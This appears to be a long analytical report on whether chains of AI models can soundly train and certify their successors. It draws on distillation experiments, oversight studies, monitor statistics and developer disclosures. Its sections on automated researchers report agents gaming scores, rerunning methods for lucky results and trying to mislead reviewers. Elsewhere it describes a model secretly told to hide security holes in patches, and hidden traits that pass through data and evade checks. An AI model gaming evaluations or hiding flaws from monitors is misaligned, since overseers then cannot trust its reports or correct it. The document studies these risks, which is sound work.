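*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that students can also inherit a teacher's preference from faithful paraphrases of ordinary text, not only from numbers. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the teacher's preference. For eagles, the increases were 11.1 and 12.8 points. The meaning of the text seems to have made little difference.

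An unsound system could therefore pass on a flaw without favouring successors like itself, just by writing some of their training data. A filter might help. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that identifies and prevents such transfer in Qwen2.5-7B without harming the model's performance on its tasks. Transfer was uneven in the same experiments. When the teacher's task was to summarise text, a preference for whales passed on nearly every time, but a preference for giraffes never did.

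### Whether the two models must share a base

A base is the pretrained model that developers train further to make other models. Cloud and colleagues explained subliminal learning by a shared starting point. They proved that if teacher and student begin with the same parameters, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher, on any data, cannot move the student further from the teacher, as measured by the loss function used to train the teacher. Their attempts to pass traits between models with different bases mostly failed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports the same failure between two model families, OLMo and Qwen. A Qwen student named the tiger in 8.4 per cent of its answers before training on numbers from an OLMo teacher that preferred tigers, and in 2.6 per cent afterwards.

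Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested in more detail what the teacher and student must have in common in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They used versions of Pythia-160M, a very small language model, that differ in their starting parameters, the order of their pretraining data, or both. A student counted as having picked up the preference if it gave the animal a higher probability than every control student did. The control students' teachers had no preference.

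| What teacher and student have in common | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting parameters, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not starting parameters | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same family, different size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

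Every row has more successes than chance would produce, so a shared base is not necessary. It still matters a lot, because the typical rise is more than ten times larger for the same model than for any pair with different starting parameters. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability, so ordinary training might transfer less.

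The advantage of a shared base also depends on the training method. In a second set of experiments, the student wrote the text and the teacher supplied its probabilities for each next word. Pairs made from the same model had no consistent advantage. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, which included Qwen2.5 and its successor Qwen3. This signal was less hidden, because the teacher's probabilities covered the names of animals. When Tang and colleagues removed those names from the training signal, almost nothing passed from Pythia-160M to a larger Pythia model.

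They also found that a model can pass on traits well but pick them up poorly. Pythia-160M passed its preference to every larger Pythia model up to one about 17 times its size, but acquired little from any of them. A chain of AI generations also runs from less capable models to more capable ones, the direction in which transfer worked. Weak transfer to one student doesn't rule out strong transfer to another, so a developer can't show that a teacher is safe by testing it on a single student.

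Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They used LoRA, which trains a small add-on to a model instead of all its parameters, and found that the effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons. It disappeared when they trained the whole model. But Tang and colleagues found transfer after training all of Pythia-160M, so training the whole model doesn't remove the effect in every model.

Nief and colleagues also found, more importantly for verifiers, that the trait appears mainly when the student is given the same system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) that it saw in training. One student trained under a ChatGPT system prompt named the wolf in 97.9 per cent of its answers under that prompt, but in only 0.9 per cent under Qwen's default. A verifier using Qwen's default prompt would have found almost no sign of the trait.

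### Ten generations and twenty

Most of these experiments stop after one step, but *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* continued to ten. The experimenters gave three copies of Qwen2.5-7B a strong preference for owls and had each copy produce number sequences. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on each set of sequences, and that copy then produced the sequences used to train the next one. They tested every generation with twenty questions that ask it to choose an animal.

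The first models mentioned owls in every answer, their immediate successors (the first generation) in 55.6 per cent of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1 per cent. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers. The decline slowed over time. Between the first and fifth generations, each generation's rate was on average 86 per cent of the previous one's, and between the fifth and tenth, 93 per cent. At the earlier pace, the tenth generation's rate would have been about 14 per cent. The rates are too noisy to show whether the preference would eventually disappear or level off above zero.

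An internal measure of the trait, based on how far a model's activations have moved in the same direction as those of the owl-loving teachers, fell more slowly still. By the tenth generation it was at 57.5 per cent of the teachers' value. The decline closely fits a curve on which the measure falls by about 7 per cent each time the number of generations doubles. On that curve, the measure would reach zero in the end, but it would take about 550 generations to fall to half its first-generation value. It would behave like the chain described earlier, whose error rate shrinks to a half, a third and a quarter of its first value, and which becomes unsound only in theory.

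The 21.1 per cent is the rate at which a model mentions owls, not the probability that a generation has the flaw. The flaw survived all thirty steps in the three lineages, without any recoveries. But the experimenters chose two of those lineages because their first models had produced plenty of usable sequences. In another lineage the trait died out at once, because the first model mostly answered with words and the filter rejected almost all of its output. Eight first models that had learned in the same way all mentioned owls every time, yet the share of their output that passed the filter ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 per cent. Their behaviour in the test did not show which of them would pass on the trait.

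Passing a test was also weak evidence that a model had lost the trait. With the default system prompt removed, the three tenth-generation models mentioned owls in none of 180 answers. The experimenters then added the internal difference between each of these models and the original to an untreated copy. Under the same empty prompt, the copy mentioned owls in about 19 per cent of its answers. The tenth generation therefore still carried something that could produce the behaviour, and a verifier relying on that prompt would have certified all three models.

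In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) studied lineages of models with visible traits. They gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, misalignment and cynicism about human nature, then repeatedly trained a fresh copy of the original model on the previous model's answers to everyday requests for advice. The traits mostly held steady or decayed, and with enough data one of them, a gushing mysticism, lasted at least 20 rounds without growing. When the training data was documents instead of conversations, the trait grew in only 12 of 270 trials. Growth was also sensitive to small changes. In one set-up, superstitious optimism grew when the first model had learned from 24 examples but nearly vanished when it had learned from 26. When traits grew in these two settings, the models usually became incoherent, and one eventually produced almost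 nothing except lucky emojis.

Traits grew reliably only in the variant where each model continued from its predecessor's parameters. Training in this variant rewarded each model for preferring its predecessor's answers to the original model's. This imitates users who like whatever the latest model does and, crudely, a verifier that favours its own kind. Some runs ended with an extreme form of the trait. When each round restarted from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared, though the trait itself remained. Developers who build successive generations by updating one model therefore risk amplifying its traits, and restarting seems to remove that risk.

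Mixing in original data helps against the loss of quality that Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024. It may do less against a hidden trait, because the trait can persist while the text remains good. No verifier had the chance to reject a generation in any of the lineages above, so they show what training alone passes on.

### Students that outdo their teachers

The evidence that errors can disappear from one model to the next comes mainly from work on skills. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know what would happen when people supervise systems more capable than themselves, and used a weak model in place of the people. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct answers. Their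 measure is the share of the gap recovered:

(strong model on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model on correct answers − weak model).

A value of 0 means that the strong model is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means that the supervisor's mistakes did no harm. The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and their pretraining compute differed by a factor of ten million. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when supervised by a GPT-2-level model. Adding a training term that encouraged confident predictions raised this to nearly 80 per cent. Recovery was poor on the task closest to alignment, predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer.

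Burns and colleagues also tested something like a chain. They trained a series of increasingly large models, each on labels from the one before it, instead of training the largest directly on the smallest one's labels. This was their best method for chess puzzles, but other methods did best on language tasks and on predicting people's preferences. The evidence for small steps therefore comes from one of the three settings.

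If α and β here refer to single answers, a student that outperforms its teacher must have a β above zero. Suppose, with invented figures, that the weak model's labels are right 70 times in 100 and the strong model's answers 80 times. Even if the strong model kept every correct answer, it must have corrected at least 10 of the 30 wrong ones, so β is at least one third. The two scores don't determine the exact values, since an α of 0.95 with a β of 0.45 fits them, as does an α of 0.85 with a β of 0.68. Over a long chain, the first pair leads to 90 per cent right answers and the second to 82. Telling the pairs apart would require comparing the two models' answers question by question.

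*Zero-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) goes further by removing the weak supervisor. Its models started from random or invalid labels and improved over repeated rounds until they performed about as well as models that had seen a few correct examples. The initial labels had little effect on final performance, as the formula predicts for a chain with a large β.

These successes were possible because the strong model already knew a good deal from pretraining and the weak labels only had to draw it out, which may not be true of aims. Burns and colleagues warn that pretraining data contain a great deal of human-level work, which may make the recovery artificially easy, and that future models may imitate their supervisors' errors more easily than the models they tested did. The owl experiment suggests a further difference, because each generation started from a fresh copy of a model with no preference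 for owls, yet training on its predecessor's numbers overrode this correct behaviour every time.

### Successive releases of real models

Planted flaws are artificial, but *The Moving Target* (2026) examines actual releases, comparing consecutive generations of open-source chat models on trustworthiness benchmarks. Across 40 comparisons, the score changed by an average of 8 points, compared with about 2 points expected by chance in a reference calculation. The later model did worse in 47.5 per cent of the comparisons.

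*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested eight releases from four families for harmful responses. Attacks succeeded 8 per cent more often on the GPT models in the later phase and 10 per cent more often on the Claude models, although Claude remained the safest family by expected harmfulness. The Pixtral and Qwen models improved by 7 and 5 per cent. Both studies show that a good result for one release does not guarantee a good result for the next. Neither can be used to estimate α, because the earlier model did not certify the later one. They also observe companies' products from outside, so a change in score may come from new training data, a new policy on refusals or some other change.

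### Checks that miss the same fault

In the paraphrase experiment, the checks shared a blind spot. The experimenters applied a strict filter for faithfulness to the source text, searched for keywords connected with the trait, and had a second judge validate the results. These methods differ, but all of them examine what the text means, and the trait passed on anyway. A fourth check of the same type would presumably have missed it too. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests testing the model that wrote the data and recording where data came from, which would look for the flaw somewhere other than in the text's meaning.

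Agreement among verifiers can also mislead when the question is easy. In the ten-generation study, a panel of seven language models from other families judged 340 answers, and its majority agreed with a simple keyword search on 339. This suggests that the keyword search is reliable, but it doesn't show how much the seven models' errors overlap, because they made almost none on such an easy question. Measuring the overlap would require giving different models questions they often get wrong and counting how often they are wrong together.

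People's errors can overlap with those of the system they are checking. Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people difficult two-choice questions and a version of GPT-4 that got 75 per cent of them right. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This was one of the two methods that brought no overall advantage, but it improved their accuracy on questions the model got wrong.

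Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment in which people with an AI assistant had outperformed both unaided people and the assistant alone. On questions of factual knowledge, participants who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to answer correctly. Much of the success might be explained by participants answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. A reviewer who does this independently checks the model only on questions they could have answered alone. If they know the answers to a fifth of the questions, they will catch about a fifth of the model's mistakes at best, and a smaller share as the remaining mistakes become concentrated in questions that few people can answer. A 2024 review of 106 experiments, which Recchia and colleagues cite, fits this pattern. People and AI together did better than either alone where people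 were better than the AI system, but where the system was better, adding a person typically made the results worse.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) tested several AI overseers working in parallel. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software problems. About half the time, the experimenters secretly told it to hide a security hole in the most thorough patch. Ten calls to a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored every patch for anything suspicious, and each call saw only four other files from the project. A rule then chose a patch by weighing thoroughness against the overseers' concern. The rule became stricter whenever the chosen patch turned out to contain a hole, and slightly more lenient when it didn't.

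Without oversight, the system used a patch with a hidden hole in 55 per cent of cases. Oversight with a target failure rate of 5 per cent reduced this to 5.0 per cent. However, the chosen patch then solved the problem only 14.3 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent without oversight. In a version with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models, the failure rate at the same target was 7.1 per cent with one overseer, 5.9 per cent with three and 4.7 per cent with ten.

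Going from one overseer to ten cut failures by a third, far less than ten independent checks should achieve. But this doesn't show that the overseers shared blind spots, because the rule relaxes whenever failures fall below the target, which pulls the rate towards 5 per cent however good the overseers are. All the overseers in a test were calls to the same model, so the experiment can't show whether a mixture of models would do better. The method also requires someone to find out after each decision whether it was a mistake, which would be hard in a chain of AI generations. Overman and Bayati allow for delayed or noisy feedback, but say their method is not well suited to very rare catastrophes.

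### Which quantities the experiments measure

| Quantity | Kind of flaw | Result | Generations covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | Planted preference for owls, passed on through numbers | No recovery in 30 steps (*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*) | Ten |
| β | Planted personalities, passed on openly | Traits mostly held or decayed (Roe and colleagues) | Up to twenty |
| β | Wrong answers due to lack of ability | Above zero (Burns and colleagues) | One, or several steps for chess |
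| α | Preference for owls arising in a lineage that began without one | None appeared (*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*) | Two |
| Dependence | Hidden traits in paraphrased text | Checks based on meaning all missed them (*You Didn't Have to Say It like That*) | One |

The entry for α is close to 1 almost by design, since nobody expects a model to become obsessed with owls on its own. But a sound generation's successor might well develop the faults developers fear, such as an objective that emerges unnoticed in training. These experiments give an example of dependence but no rate, because none of them measures how often two different models miss the same fault.

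The best evidence on β barely constrains the long-run value. Even if the thirty steps without recovery were independent and unselected, they would be compatible with any β up to about 0.10. With an α of 0.99, the long-run value could then be anywhere from zero to 0.9. If β were 0.02, it would take about 150 steps to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one recovery.

These numbers also leave out certification, because a flawed model in the lineages wrote the training data for the next model but never judged it. In a chain of verifiers, β depends on both the training data and the judgement. Still, the owl experiment shows that researchers can build unsound models on purpose and follow their descendants for ten generations at modest cost. If each model also had to choose among several candidate successors, some with the flaw and some without, its choices would show how much an unsound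 verifier's judgement adds to what training already passes on.

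## What AI developers report about models checking models

AI companies already use their models to write code for new models, oversee other models' work and devise safety training. People remain in charge, so these companies run only parts of a chain of AI verifiers.

### How much of the work models lead

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its Claude models do. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress, which runs from no AI involvement to AI that works with no human in the loop. One level below full autonomy, the model "leads", meaning that it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from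 less than 1 per cent in February. Claude at least collaborated closely with people in more than 90 per cent of the work, and it did none of the work fully autonomously.

Anthropic took these figures from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to do the rating. The estimate of how much the company relies on Claude therefore depends on Claude's ratings, and outsiders can't repeat the rating because the records are private.

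The share matters because β tends to fall as an unsound model does more to shape its successor, unless human supervision compensates.

Anthropic also disclosed that in a sample week in July, about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work. In research done by AI, the share was 12 per cent. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, these figures are conservative because work that served safety and capability equally was counted as capability work. The figures don't show whether safety research is keeping pace with capability research.

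METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises its findings. By October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI, but this estimate is also very uncertain. Staff still used the models mainly as assistants.

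Faster progress means more generations a year or larger capability gaps between them. In the imaginary chain with an α of 0.99 and a β of zero, the probability of soundness halves every 69 generations. That takes 23 years at three generations a year, but less than 12 at six. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models from METR's report. One finished training in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. Staff were already using unreleased models in their research, so anyone who followed the chain through Anthropic's public releases would miss some of the models in it.

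### Monitoring agents at work

In August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. An automated monitor screened every action before it took effect. Over the month it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system looked at agents' activity afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those a week reached people.

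These are the most detailed figures on AI oversight that Anthropic has given, but they don't measure how well the monitor works. The low rate of blocking could mean that one decision in 47,000 was harmful and the monitor caught them all, that one in 4,700 was harmful and it caught a tenth, or that most of the blocked actions were harmless. To choose between these explanations, someone would have to examine a random sample of the decisions that the monitor let through. Even a perfect record wouldn't give α, because the monitor judges single actions, not whether a model deserves to judge its successor.

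The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that by mid-2026 Claude wrote so much of Anthropic's code that human review had become the bottleneck. That puts pressure on a company to automate the review as well.

### Automated alignment researchers

In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), Anthropic noted that frontier models were now helping to develop their successors, and described an experiment in which Claude agents looked for better ways to supervise strong models with weak ones. The agents made progress, but they also gamed the scoring in ways the researchers hadn't anticipated. Anthropic concluded that the main difficulty in alignment research was shifting from generating and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can work towards without exploiting them.

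Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, picked ten kinds of misbehaviour that existing public tests can measure, and had Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce each one. They mention the warning by Bowkis and colleagues that automated researchers are dangerous where people can't reliably judge the results, and argue that their own tasks are safer because a benchmark determines whether a fix works.

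Five copies of Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each copy studied earlier results, proposed a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any score, and used it to train a small open model for about half an hour. A separate program then tested the model on three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, a method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untreated model and a perfect result. Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero overall. They rejected methods that significantly harmed the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

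| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share of gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States what it privately knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request wrapped in an attack | 67% |
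| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group drive its answer | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently about what it does not know | 39% |
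| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The leading methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had trained. That is good evidence that the agents changed the models' behaviour and not just their scores.

Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety research had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. But the people could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy scores. If 150 equally good methods had scores with a random error of 3 points (an invented figure), the highest would on average look about 8 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias. A laboratory that trains many candidate successors and keeps the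 one its verifier rates highest would face the same bias.

In this experiment, Opus 4.8 read the code for every method before it ran, to check that it used no test data and didn't copy a stronger model. Another monitor compared the code with the written description, and in some benchmarks a language model graded the answers. People chose the failures, the benchmarks and the rules, but Opus 4.8 both proposed the methods and checked them, so it could have missed the same kind of cheating in both roles.

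After each run, a monitor searched the agents' work for cheating, and Opus 4.8 reviewed the cases the monitor flagged. Opus 4.8 confirmed 39 cases in 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of them, an agent had rerun an unchanged method, hoping for a better score by chance. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight an agent tried to mislead the reviewer, with some cases counted in more than one category. Only one, a rerun that scored well by chance, reached the top three for its failure.

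Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's attempts still tend to show in its written reasoning, but it adds that this might not be true of future models. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI has already acknowledged that its newest model's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6. As with the blocked actions, the 2.4 per cent counts only the cheating that the monitor found. If it found half, the true rate was 4.9 per cent. The experimenters could measure the monitor's miss rate by including known cases of cheating among the attempts it checks.

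Work with less clear-cut goals has gone less well. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation. Each run produced a couple of hundred batches of code changes in dense jargon, and researchers who read them often formed mistaken impressions. When told to raise a score, the agents sometimes cheated brazenly and unpredictably. They also tended to misunderstand the intent of a task when a metric was used as a proxy for it. Three case studies can't show how common these problems are, but judging whether a successor is sound seems more like these projects than like a sycophancy benchmark.

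### A weaker model aligns a stronger one

Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment that resembles a link in a chain of AI generations. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, that had received some initial safety training but not most of Anthropic's usual programme. Sonnet 5 could only create training data, not invent new training methods, and it had to address all ten failures together. The experimenters rejected any attempt that made one failure significantly worse, made the model better at noticing tests, or made it refuse more harmless requests.

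In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 datasets. The best contained only about 2,400 examples and closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. The version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released, after its full safety training, closed 72 per cent.

This is an impressive result for a process that needs so little data, but it is much weaker as evidence about α. The two models are nearly equal in general ability, with 156 and 158 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, so the experiment provides little evidence about larger steps. Sonnet 5 worked to improve results on Petri, a tool that simulates adversarial conversations, and the comparison with the released model also used Petri. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. A single success is also compatible with almost any α, since even if α were 0.05, one trial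 in twenty would succeed.

Sonnet 5 also did not have to certify anything. The experimenters knew how well the finished Opus 4.8 behaved and could compare against it. In a chain that humans could no longer check, there would be no finished version to compare against, and somebody would have to decide whether 65 per cent was enough.

Sonnet 5 itself had passed an assessment before its release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and their results, rates its alignment risk as very low but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. Each model in a series could be rated "very low" even if the risk rose from one model to the next.

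### Assessments that lean on earlier ones

Some certificates already depend on earlier ones. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, and the model's *System Card* (2026) compares it with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new worrying alignment properties. If the assessment of Fable 5 was mistaken, part of the case for Opus 5 fails too.

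Here the link is between two assessments, not two verifiers, since Fable 5 did not approve Opus 5. The reasoning is sensible for a model no more capable than its predecessor. But a reliable verdict matters most when a model goes beyond all earlier ones, and the reasoning can't support such a model. Examples are Claude Fable 5.1 and its less restricted counterpart Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) describes as advancing the frontier.

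Developers also revise their evidence after release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it is the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability, meaning that with suitable tools it can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On 22 September OpenAI corrected the model's results on a health benchmark that it had misconfigured, and said it had updated some of its alignment evaluations. Neither change shows that Astra is unsafe, but if a later model had taken over some of the certification work in those 19 days, it would have relied on the uncorrected results.

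A developer must combine its evidence into one judgement about whether a system is safe enough. Bowkis and colleagues call this an overall safety assessment and point out that it can be wrong even when every piece of evidence is right. Research agents share weights, training data and methods, so they may share blind spots.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a system is as likely to be sound as not, and that it passes five tests. Each test passes a sound system with probability 0.95 and an unsound one with probability 0.20. If the tests are independent, the probability that the system is unsound is 0.04 per cent. If instead a tenth of unsound systems have a fault that all five tests miss, and the tests are otherwise independent, the probability is 11 per cent. Each test still passes 20 per cent of unsound systems, so its reported error rate is accurate in both cases.

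Bowkis and colleagues expect this to be worse when AI systems produce the evidence. Developers train agents until reviewers stop finding mistakes, which removes only the mistakes people notice. The remaining mistakes may also look unlike human ones, so reviewers' experience of each other's mistakes won't help much.

Chen and colleagues suggest using past generations of models to predict which failures will appear in the next one. A developer could also use these records to roughly estimate α, by asking an old model to assess a successor whose faults are now known and counting how often it was right. None of the Anthropic or OpenAI reports covered here gives such a count. Estimating β would still require verifiers built to be unsound.

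### Outside evaluators

An outside check can interrupt the chain and raise its long-run value if the evaluators get their information from sources other than the models' verdicts and someone acts on their findings. METR's dealings with Anthropic in 2026 show how far one such arrangement met these conditions.

In February 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, including the risk that AI would automate its research. METR (2026) reviewed that part and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey about how people used the model, which METR thought was weak evidence because of its sample size, its questions and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such surveys. METR also objected that the argument overlooked that research could accelerate greatly before it was fully automated. By November it was reporting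 roughly that kind of acceleration at a company where AI did not fully automate any of the research.

The disagreement did not end in a joint verdict. METR first reviewed the report as it stood in April. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) then took into account changes METR expected Anthropic to make, but METR's objections about the survey and the missing possibility remained. Both the report and the review covered models up to Claude Opus 4.6, and METR noted that they did not apply to the newer Claude Mythos Preview. An outside check that takes months may cover a model that the chain no longer uses.

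For the November assessment, METR had far better access, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. Including those models raised the estimated acceleration from 1.7 times, the figure in the system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, to 1.9. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* adds that the card for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report, had estimated at least 1.5. METR also compared the public and private versions of an August risk report and said that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

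Readers outside Anthropic and METR must still take much of METR's judgement on trust, as one more certificate. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but defended them in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

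METR is independent in the ways that matter most for this purpose. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies have given it free access to their models. But it had no power to fix what it found. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing such risks. Anthropic said it would publish its own analysis of where it stood. METR had assessed the speed of research, not whether any particular model was sound, so even an unredacted report would not have been the kind of audit that keeps justification from decaying along a chain.

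Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, to verify safety practices and report incidents. These evaluators could read a random sample of the decisions that the monitor allowed and estimate how many it should have blocked, which the monitoring figures don't show. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one in 47,000 allowed decisions was wrong, they would have to examine about 141,000 and find no errors. People could hardly read that many without help from AI models, and if those models were versions of Claude, they might miss the same errors as the monitor.
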